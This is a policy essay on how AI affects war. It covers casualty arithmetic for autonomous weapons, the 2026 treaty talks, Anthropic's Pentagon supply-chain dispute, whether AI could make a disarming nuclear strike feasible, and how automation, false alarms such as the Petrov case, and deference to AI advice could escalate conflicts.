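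In Bogosian's survey of recent wars, the civilian share runs from 0.3 per cent in the Falklands to between 73 and 84 per cent in Kosovo, and he considers 50 per cent a reasonable expectation. At that share, according to his first post, robots would increase total deaths only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought it could be above or below a third.

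The calculation is much less favourable when only one side has the machines. By Bogosian's figures, the Iraq War killed 4,800 coalition soldiers, 35,000 Iraqi fighters and 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Replacing every coalition soldier with a machine would have prevented about 3.4 per cent of those deaths, so an increase of less than 4 per cent in the number of such wars would cancel the benefit. Bogosian accepts that automation might make such interventions more frequent, but replies that military operations to stabilise a country do good at least half the time. Another reader disputed this premise, arguing that Islamic State could not have grown if nobody had destabilised Iraq first.

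Bogosian also expects machines to behave at least as well as soldiers, because they feel no anger or fatigue and because armies would only adopt weapons that can tell their own troops from the enemy. He argues that a machine able to do that could also recognise civilians. This argument is plausible when soldiers wear uniforms, but much less so when fighters dress like civilians. His example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships and has killed two people in accidents. He estimates that hand-operated guns would have required extra sailors, and that 2.5 of them would have died in attacks and collisions. That difference is far too small to show which kind of gun is safer.

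Even if Bogosian is right about ordinary wars, the soldiers' lives saved could not outweigh a modest rise in the chance of nuclear war. Aguirre's critic came to accept this during their exchange, writing that the risk of nuclear escalation now seemed much more important than some of the direct effects.

### AI companies as suppliers and as a restraint

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Russian developers had used AI to build software for one-way attack drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to a Guardian report of this statement when describing the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the statement alone does not establish that the drone in that strike carried such software.

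Russia already had experienced drone programmers, so AI may have mostly saved them time rather than given them a new ability. The same help would matter more to a small state or an armed group with few programmers. Bogosian doubted the threat of drone terrorism partly because the software would be hard to get. That obstacle shrinks as AI models get better at writing code, but attackers would still need thousands of working drones.

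AI companies can refuse such requests and close accounts, but only if they recognise who is asking. Experience with hardware is discouraging. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin computers directly to Russia, but they are apparently easy to buy from resellers, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus article.

A company has even less power over its own government. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority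 accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

The case concerns the terms on which a government can buy AI, not whether autonomous weapons are lawful. But in 2026 the American government showed that it was willing to punish a supplier for setting limits, which makes refusal riskier for the next company that objects. This also complicates one of Bogosian's complaints, that protests by Western engineers would weaken democracies without affecting their rivals. His example was Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that supplied targeting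 data, after employees objected and eleven resigned.

### The treaty talks

The United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed their appeals for binding global rules in August 2026, JURIST reports. Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, told Gault (2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*) that the ICRC wants to prohibit some categories of autonomous weapons and restrict others. It would prohibit weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict. Before the November conference, the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported the request.

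The conference did not start treaty negotiations. A clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, who supports a treaty, but the majority gave up much of that position during the drafting. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both halves of that phrase. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

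Like Russia, the United States resisted binding rules. It proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several of these countries make or export military drones, so a treaty without them would leave out much of the relevant production.

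NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators insisted the result was better than nothing. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*). Because the new text also requires consensus, any one country can still block binding rules in 2028.

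Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage exports and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not directly limit the states with the largest factories.

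### Whether a ban could be verified

An inspector can count drones in a warehouse but cannot tell by looking whether they need a pilot, because a software change can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. It is also hard to check how drones are used, since a drone without a radio link leaves investigators little evidence of how it chose its target.

Inspections intrusive enough to examine software would also reveal how a country's weapons work and how to defeat them. A 2020 article in the *American Political Science Review* argues that this conflict between transparency and security is why arms control is rare. The conflict is especially severe for a weapon whose main advantage is its code.

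Some of Aguirre's readers doubted that any law on AI weapons would help. One objected that requiring human approval changes little if the person just presses "confirm" without understanding the choice. Gisel's account of soldiers supports this, since he says people trust automated advice more when they are tired, stressed and hurried. Another reader argued that campaigners should produce a workable treaty text before demanding a ban, because treaties have to be simple, attract people looking for loopholes and are very hard to repeal once out of date.

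Aguirre replied that doing nothing is also a policy, because armed forces will adopt their own rules whatever campaigners do. He compared a ban to the Biological Weapons Convention, which he thinks made the world safer without harming the biotechnology industry much. But that convention has no inspectors to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

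Aguirre answers this better by distinguishing between stopping every weapon and stopping an open arms race. A state could hide a few thousand autonomous drones from any inspector, but it would have much more trouble hiding the millions needed to kill a million people, along with the factories and the training. A limit on the total number of small armed drones would therefore be easier to check than a rule about their software. But it would also cover piloted drones, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up the weapon that causes most of the casualties in their war.

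## Judging whether AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible

A limit on small armed drones would do nothing about nuclear weapons, which can kill far more people. Nuclear states have avoided attacking each other largely because they fear retaliation, and some analysts think AI could remove that fear. To do that, AI would have to help one state destroy or block nearly all of another's nuclear weapons before they reached their targets.

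### Why secure retaliation deters an attack

A state has a second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to devastate the attacker in return. When two rivals both have one, striking first is suicidal. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. It depends on how many weapons would survive rather than how many a state owns, so governments work hard to protect them. The United States divides its weapons between silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

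On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, pointed out that a weaker state's ability to launch a second strike also limits what a stronger state can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and by their figures the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the United States can't dictate to Russia or North Korea on the matters they care about most. A state that could take away its rivals' second strike would escape this limit and could gain a great deal from the threat of attack alone.

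### The conditions for a disarming strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at the same time. Pimpale thinks AI could help with all of them.

| Requirement | Why it is hard | How AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Forestall launch on warning | The victim may fire as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles | Cyberattacks that confuse or delay the warning |
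| Find and destroy submarines | They are quiet, and a single one can carry up to 200 warheads | Combining faint signals from many sensors |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They move, hide and travel among decoys | Searching satellite images much faster |
| Destroy silos | Their locations are known, but only a near-direct hit destroys one | More accurate missiles |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Interceptors are few, expensive and easily fooled | Cheaper and better interceptors |
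| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Leaders recoil from killing millions of people | Smaller, more accurate warheads that cause less fallout |

The attacker would have only minutes to do most of this. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which is long enough for the victim to launch its own missiles. Cyberattacks might gain some time, but the attacker can't test them on the real target without revealing them. Killing the victim's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders in case a nuclear attack destroys the country, and Russia has a system called Perimeter for the same situation.

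Pimpale's argument about the taboo is the least convincing on his list. He argues that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars. But the lower figure applies only if the strike works, and retaliation for a failed strike could kill millions of the attacker's own people. History is also against him, since the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to attack it. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back because they doubted the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to start another war.

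### How small failures multiply

Suppose a country has 1,500 warheads ready to use, which is roughly what Russia and the United States each deploy on their long-range forces. A strike that destroys 98 per cent of them leaves 30. If the attacker's missile defences stop 90 per cent of those, three get through:

1,500 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 3

Aguirre estimated that a warhead over San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. At that rate, three warheads would kill 600,000, even if the strike and the defence had both worked extremely well.

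If the attacker's defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the 30 surviving warheads, three will get through on average. The chance of stopping all 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, if each interception succeeds or fails independently. For an even chance of stopping them all, the defences would need a 97.7 per cent chance of stopping each one. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need 99.8 per cent.

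Numerically, a disarming strike is much easier against a small arsenal. The table applies the same two success rates to attacks on Russia or the United States, on China (which had about 600 warheads in 2025, according to the Pentagon), and on an imaginary small nuclear power.

| Warheads before the strike | Left after the strike | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
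| 1,500 | 30 | 3 | 4% |
| 600 | 12 | 1.2 | 28% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Warheads also survive in groups, which these averages don't show. If the attacker misses one submarine with 200 warheads, a defence that stops 90 per cent of them still lets 20 through. If the victim has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all eight is only 66 per cent. AI that can find 95 per cent of submarines could therefore still fall well short of being able to disarm a nuclear power.

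A 90 per cent defence is also far beyond anything that exists. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If they were spread evenly over 30 warheads and the enemy used no decoys, they would stop about 20.

Strategists disagree about whether a few warheads getting through would matter. Most academics hold that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do such terrible damage that destroying the other nine-tenths is pointless. American policy has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The academic view makes sense in peacetime, when no plausible gain would be worth losing three cities. Damage limitation makes sense in a crisis, which is when an imperfect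 disarming capability is most dangerous. A leader convinced that the enemy was about to attack would be comparing being hit by three warheads with being hit by 1,500, and might decide to strike.

### Hiding and finding

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think retaliation will probably survive advances in AI, partly because hiding weapons is easier than finding them. An attacker looking for submarines would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. AI could combine weak clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, some in waters the enemy patrols.

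Pimpale is more hopeful about satellites. Under some conditions, radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Neither kind could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to do that. He concedes that several of these methods have hard physical limits and that none would be enough without the others.

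Submarines were once easier to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. An American admiral who served in the mid-1980s later said that "we could do a body count" of them. The United States seems to have lost this ability. Winter-Levy adds that even at its best, US tracking never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

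Specialists disagree about whether missile submarines will remain hard to find. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two scholars of nuclear strategy, argue that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the searching side. Tom Stefanick, who examined the technologies in more detail, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides progress together, but replies that one side might have much better AI. He thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years to enter service even if AI did most of the design work, while a new satellite might take one or two. The searching side could then upgrade its satellites several times before the other side could field a new submarine.

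*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the same concern with a thought experiment. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, there would be a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues stress how uncertain the technology is. But navies choose submarines decades in advance, and they can't easily replace a whole fleet if a new sensor exposes it.

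Mobile launchers look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software could shrink by orders of magnitude the area that an attacker has to search. But the defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoy trucks or making the real ones drive faster. In a crisis, it could also attack the attacker's satellites. Most of these measures don't require advanced AI, so a country that is behind in AI can still use them.

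Better AI could also improve deception. An article from the Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines and that software could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite data. It predicts that the old contest between hiding and finding will speed up, and that any lead may be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

Some targets can survive an attack even when the attacker knows where they are. Winter-Levy gives the example of command bunkers 700 metres underground, which would probably withstand a direct nuclear hit.

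### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale's main argument is that the requirements for a disarming strike can physically be met, but that meeting them on the necessary scale has always been far too expensive. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold. If one state had a large AI lead, its costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same.

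His example uses the cost-exchange ratio. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up, because it must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If AI reduces the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the ratio reverses and it makes sense to keep building interceptors.

However, that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even then, the two sides would spend equal amounts only if every interceptor hit a real warhead. If stopping each missile took two interceptors, defence would still cost twice as much as the missiles.

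To show that a large reduction is realistic, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of the total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers, plus test sites, fuel and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Almost entirely office work |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Factory and launch workers, production engineers, materials and components |

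If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still pay the cost of revenues, which is 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, so their total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A $10 million interceptor would then cost $3.1 million to $5.1 million, and the missile would still be much cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of revenues to fall three- to fivefold, and reaching the $100,000 in Pimpale's example would require it to fall 31- to 51-fold.

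Some of that extra saving is plausible. Pimpale points out that part of the cost of revenues pays for engineers, and that many components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If AI reduced costs for every supplier in the supply chain, component prices could fall a lot.

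But components still need physical tests, and technicians have to weld and assemble them. Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, so he can't count on robots to do this work. Generalising from the two companies may also overstate how useful AI would be in an arms build-up, because both spend heavily on developing new rockets. A factory making thousands of identical interceptors would probably spend a larger share on labour and materials.

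Pimpale also cites a study that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. This is a reason to expect AI to affect aerospace manufacturing, but we can't infer from it how far prices will fall.

Pimpale's longer article predicts that an American ground-based interceptor could fall in price from $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already make one for perhaps a quarter of the current price without AI. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he expects AI to make little difference to that cost because most of it is manual labour and materials. With one silo per interceptor, the combined price would fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to share the cost.

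He calls the size of the reduction "the central uncertainty" in his case for missile defence, and notes that much of the knowledge needed to run a production line is tacit, meaning workers learn it by experience and rarely write it down. AI that can do most office and design work may well arrive before the mid-2030s, but his forecast for factories is more doubtful.

### The price of a missile shield

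The cost argument matters most for missile defence, because a good enough system would stop the weapons that the first strike missed. Pimpale's figures for missile defence are also the furthest from official ones.

Pimpale proposes putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit, where they could hit missiles shortly after launch. He estimates that this would cost about $20 billion, half for launching the interceptors and half for the interceptors themselves, at $100,000 each. The United States is already planning a smaller system of this kind as part of President Trump's missile shield, Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a shield like the one Trump ordered at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office's assumed average of $22 million for each space interceptor, reported in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space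 At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, is 220 times Pimpale's figure.

Interceptors in low orbit have to be replaced about every five years, so the annual cost matters as much as the initial one. The table shows both for 100,000 interceptors.

| Price of each interceptor | Initial cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (budget office) | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |
| $7.3 million (threefold reduction) | $730 billion | $147 billion |
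| $2.2 million (tenfold reduction) | $220 billion | $44 billion |
| $200,000 (Pimpale, including launch) | $20 billion | $4 billion |

The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. It could afford the system if it cost a tenth of the official price, but would struggle to if it cost a third. Cheaper rockets would not help much, because the budget office attributes less than 5 per cent of the cost to launches.

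The Congressional Budget Office's estimate that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion is disputed. The office called the figure "one illustrative approach", not the cost of a specific plan (Hussein, 2026). NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the general in charge of Golden Dome told lawmakers such estimates just multiply the cost of older systems. But he has also conceded that space interceptors may be too expensive to build, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026).

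It is also unclear how many missiles 100,000 interceptors could stop, since most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale assumes that it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile, so 100,000 could stop ten fired from the same place. The budget office assumes that 7,800 could engage ten missiles at once. At that rate, 100,000 could engage about 128. The estimates differ partly because of different assumptions about how fast the interceptors are and how quickly they can be launched.

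Even the higher number would not be enough to stop a full Russian attack. The budget office says Russia or China could use their existing forces to overwhelm the smaller system it priced. Pimpale agrees that a defence against an intact arsenal is probably implausible. He wants the shield only for the few dozen missiles that might survive a disarming strike, and would add a layer of ground-based interceptors. That goal is more reasonable, but the shield's success would depend on how thoroughly the attacker had already destroyed the submarines, launchers and silos.

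Winter-Levy adds that decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. A state could also bypass the shield by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles, as Russia hopes to do with its nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon. Pimpale thinks such a torpedo could be found and stopped near the coast, but the state planning a disarming strike would have to build another system to do this.

### The need for near-certainty

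Winter-Levy and Lalwani's best argument is that a president might not trust an AI system enough to order a strike. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to risk the country on it. No one could rehearse the attack. The system might also have mistaken decoys for real weapons, and it would be hard for anyone to know.

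This argument would hold despite many surprises in sensors or interceptors, because it depends on leaders being cautious rather than on any particular technology. A leader who trusted AI too much, or who expected to be attacked within hours, might accept much worse odds.

It also depends on rivals having time to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improves from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, a country's forces could be vulnerable until it responds. They think armed forces would still need much longer to test and adopt the new systems, but they want governments to take the possibility seriously.

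Winter-Levy distinguishes between advances that rivals can see and advances they can't. Rivals would notice a country launching thousands of interceptors or filling the sea with sensors, but they might not know if its software suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collects. Such hidden progress could expose submarines and launchers, but it could not build missile defences. As long as that is true, a country that attacked after a secret breakthrough would have almost no protection against the weapons its strike missed.

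### Whether deterrents only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, takes the possibility of rapid AI progress much more seriously. It agrees that destroying an arsenal would probably remain too uncertain to attempt, and that a missile shield would be hugely expensive and take years to build. It considers a strike combined with a shield more plausible. Its main claim is that nuclear weapons "only buy time", which a country can use to develop its own AI and better-protected forces. The essay argues that a country that can't do so will eventually lose its ability to deter.

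The essay reaches different conclusions for different countries:

- China could probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could respond to each American advance.
- Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay expects its economy and armed forces to become obsolete, until it is vulnerable to political collapse.
- Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

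The conclusion about small powers fits the leakage calculation, in which an arsenal of 50 warheads is far easier to eliminate than one of 1,500. The conclusion about Russia is weaker because the essay relies on the example of the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the economic strain of the arms race. Its nuclear weapons still worked, and no one tried to disarm it. North Korea is a better test of how economic weakness affects deterrence, and it has resisted far richer enemies for decades.

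The essay also describes a way to get around deterrence without a disarming strike. A state with a large lead could make a series of small demands, none of them serious enough to justify nuclear war. The essay acknowledges that nobody can predict which demand would provoke one. The strategy might weaken a rival without killing anyone, or it might start a nuclear war.

Pimpale describes three options for the weaker state. It can build more weapons, but if the leader's costs have fallen enough, each new silo will cost more to build than to defeat. It can try to close the gap by sabotaging the leader's AI, though direct attacks on data centres would probably start a war. Or it can negotiate, but the leader would have little reason to give up its advantage. Building more weapons becomes a much better option if the leader's costs fall two- to fourfold rather than tenfold or more, because missiles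 would then remain cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them.

### What the fear of a disarming strike can do

Lieber and Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. No state has attempted a disarming strike in that time. But governments that believe such warnings may change how they handle their weapons, which can be dangerous even if the warnings are wrong.

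The first likely change is a larger arsenal. The Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025 and may have 1,000 by 2030. These figures are only weak evidence that China feared a disarming strike, since they don't show why it expanded. The Soviet Union's expansion of its stockpile in response to American missile defence plans is better documented. According to TWZ, the Congressional Budget Office thinks Russia and China might also expand theirs in response to a new American missile defence system, even though they could already overwhelm it.

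States may also prepare to launch more quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a state that fears losing its weapons has to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason China moved towards launch on warning. The danger is that a state could launch in response to a false alarm. In 1980, President Carter's national security adviser received a call in the night saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. About a minute before he planned to wake the president, he learned that it was a mistake.

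Fear of a disarming strike could make accidental nuclear war much more likely, even if no one had built a working capability to carry one out. Suppose, as an invented example, that a serious false alarm happens once a decade and a leader has a one in 1,000 chance of responding to it with a launch. The chance of an accidental nuclear war over 20 years is then about 0.2 per cent. If this fear raises the chance of a launch to one in 100, the 20-year risk rises to about 2 per cent. That increase would be within the range of 0.05 to 2 percentage points that Aguirre's calculation produced for AI weapons as a whole.

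Winter-Levy points out that steps meant to protect weapons can also cause accidents. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash. Submarines that communicate less are harder to find but harder to control. Letting junior officers launch weapons in an emergency makes an attack on the leadership less likely to prevent retaliation, but it makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

Beliefs about a rival's AI are especially likely to be wrong because outsiders can't count AI as they count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rival governments may therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that proved the test had happened. According to the Modern War Institute article, there will probably be no equivalent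 evidence when a rival's AI crosses an important threshold.

Uncertainty can make war more or less likely. According to the same article, it can drive arms races and aggressive spying, but it can also discourage a first strike, because an attacker who isn't sure where the weapons are has more reason to wait. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is uncertain. An attacker who doubts that a strike would work is less likely to launch one, but a defender who doubts that its weapons would survive is under pressure to launch early.

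Governments can influence the defender's doubts with fairly modest steps. Lalwani recommends checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keeping lines of communication open between rivals, and being careful with public claims about racing to build a decisive AI weapon. Such claims may help win funding at home, but a rival's military planners will hear them too and have to plan for the possibility that they are true.

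## Judging whether automation makes wars start or spread

A nuclear war could begin with something much smaller than a disarming strike, such as a border clash, an accident at sea or a mistaken warning. AI might make such events more common or more likely to escalate. This could happen through four main mechanisms, each of which leads to a larger war only if every step in it occurs.

| Mechanism | Steps from automation to a larger war |
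|---|---|
| Fewer soldiers at risk | Machines replace soldiers, leaders expect fewer deaths on their own side, voters object less, leaders enter a conflict they would have avoided, and it grows |
| Machine speed | Rival forces operate close together, both let software decide when to fire, one system makes a mistake, the other responds, and many people die before leaders can intervene |
| False alarms | Software reports an attack that isn't happening, other checks fail or come too late, leaders believe the report, and they retaliate |
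| Deference to advice | Software recommends a forceful response, people lack the time or knowledge to check it, they accept it, and the rival responds in kind |

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Removing soldiers from danger may make leaders more willing to act, but it can also make the resulting incidents less serious. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that the 150 deaths his generals expected would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if Iran had killed a crew.

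If drones doubled the number of such incidents but halved the chance that each one led to war, the overall risk would stay about the same. Nobody has measured either effect. Between nuclear powers, fear of nuclear retaliation is a much stronger restraint than fear of losing soldiers, and automation does not remove it. Fewer military casualties therefore seem more likely to increase attacks by strong states on weak ones than to start a nuclear war directly.

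Automation could also make a war spread by giving one side too large an advantage. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told the journalist Joshua Keating that if the United States used AI so much better than China that it was rapidly winning a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away (Keating 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

### Machines reacting to machines

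The fear of a "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 2010, from which share prices recovered in less than an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but no one can do the same once two navies have started firing at each other.

The comparison with automated trading is limited because a trading program can place thousands of orders a second, while ships and aircraft have to find targets, wait for missiles to arrive and reload. Software that controls a fleet's defences also can't launch nuclear missiles unless someone has connected it to them. More likely, leaders would learn of a battle that had already killed hundreds of people and have to decide what to do while angry, frightened and poorly informed.

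A machine can also make the other side's decision harder without making an error. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear specialist, gave Keating the example of a non-nuclear American long-range missile that fails on its way to a target in China. An AI system managing the battle might reassign the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That choice is efficient, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack.

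At a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, one panelist argued that slow human channels, such as diplomatic messages, help in a crisis because they give rivals time to calm down (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). But militaries usually buy AI to decide faster than the enemy.

Some strategists think automatic responses could prevent a war by making a threat more believable. In a 2019 paper, Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy telling the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis that machines would automatically fire on any ship that crossed the American blockade. Soviet leaders might have believed this more readily than a threat Kennedy could withdraw. But Kennedy would have had to trust the machines not to fire by mistake, and could not have made a last-minute exception.

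### False alarms and the Petrov case

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

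Petrov reported a malfunction, not an attack, to his superiors. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

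The example below uses invented figures to show why an alarm is hard to judge. In this example, the system never misses a real attack.

| Situation | Chance of a real attack that night | Chance of a false alarm that night | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, with better software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

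An alarm that an officer could safely dismiss in a calm period has an even chance of being real in a crisis. Better software makes false alarms ten times rarer, but it also gives leaders more reason to believe each alarm. If leaders became more than ten times as likely to retaliate after a false alarm, the better software would increase the risk of an accidental war.

AI might not have done worse than Petrov. Modern image recognition might have identified the reflections if its training data had included similar ones. A language model could probably also identify five missiles as an unlikely first strike. But no one has data from a real nuclear attack to train a warning system on, and the next false alarm may have a new cause.

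The design of the system matters as much as the quality of the AI. Petrov could see that the satellites and the radar disagreed. Software that merged both into a single confidence score might have hidden the disagreement, which was some of the best evidence he had. A safer design would keep the sources separate and show an officer where they conflict.

The Petrov case is also weaker evidence for human judgement than people often assume. He was not the last person in the chain, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. People have also made dangerous mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Every crisis on record ended without nuclear war, so we can't infer from these crises how often human judgement would fail.

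### Deferring to machine advice

A leader can keep full authority over a decision and still rely on AI for the reasoning behind it. The general commanding US forces in South Korea told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions, according to Keating. Mistaken AI advice is most likely to lead to escalation when the system has processed far more information than the leader, because the leader then has no easy way to find the mistake.

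American forces used AI widely in the 2026 bombing of Iran. One strike mistakenly hit a school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, mostly children. It is not clear whether AI contributed. According to Keating, some press coverage has compared the strike to the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which caused a diplomatic crisis. A similar mistake during a confrontation over Taiwan could be much more dangerous, whether a person or a machine made it.

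### Six routes to nuclear use

Maas and colleagues look specifically at nuclear weapons and describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk that someone uses them:

1. Launch decisions. AI authorises a launch, or chooses the targets after a launch order without people checking them.
2. Pressure on leaders. AI speeds up the conflict and leaves less time to decide. Even a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could hurry a decision.
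3. Supporting systems. AI fails in something that nuclear forces rely on, such as the electrical grid or the computers that hold intelligence.
4. Bad information. AI-generated disinformation makes it hard to know what is happening.
5. Cyberattacks. AI helps someone to attack nuclear command systems, or an attack on ordinary military computers looks like an attack on nuclear ones.
6. The military balance. AI makes a disarming strike look possible, drones watching nuclear forces look like preparation for an attack, or governments in a race adopt unsafe systems too early.

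Several of these routes could lead to a war that neither side wanted. A leader might act on false information, a technical failure might cause an unauthorized launch, or a third party might trick two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

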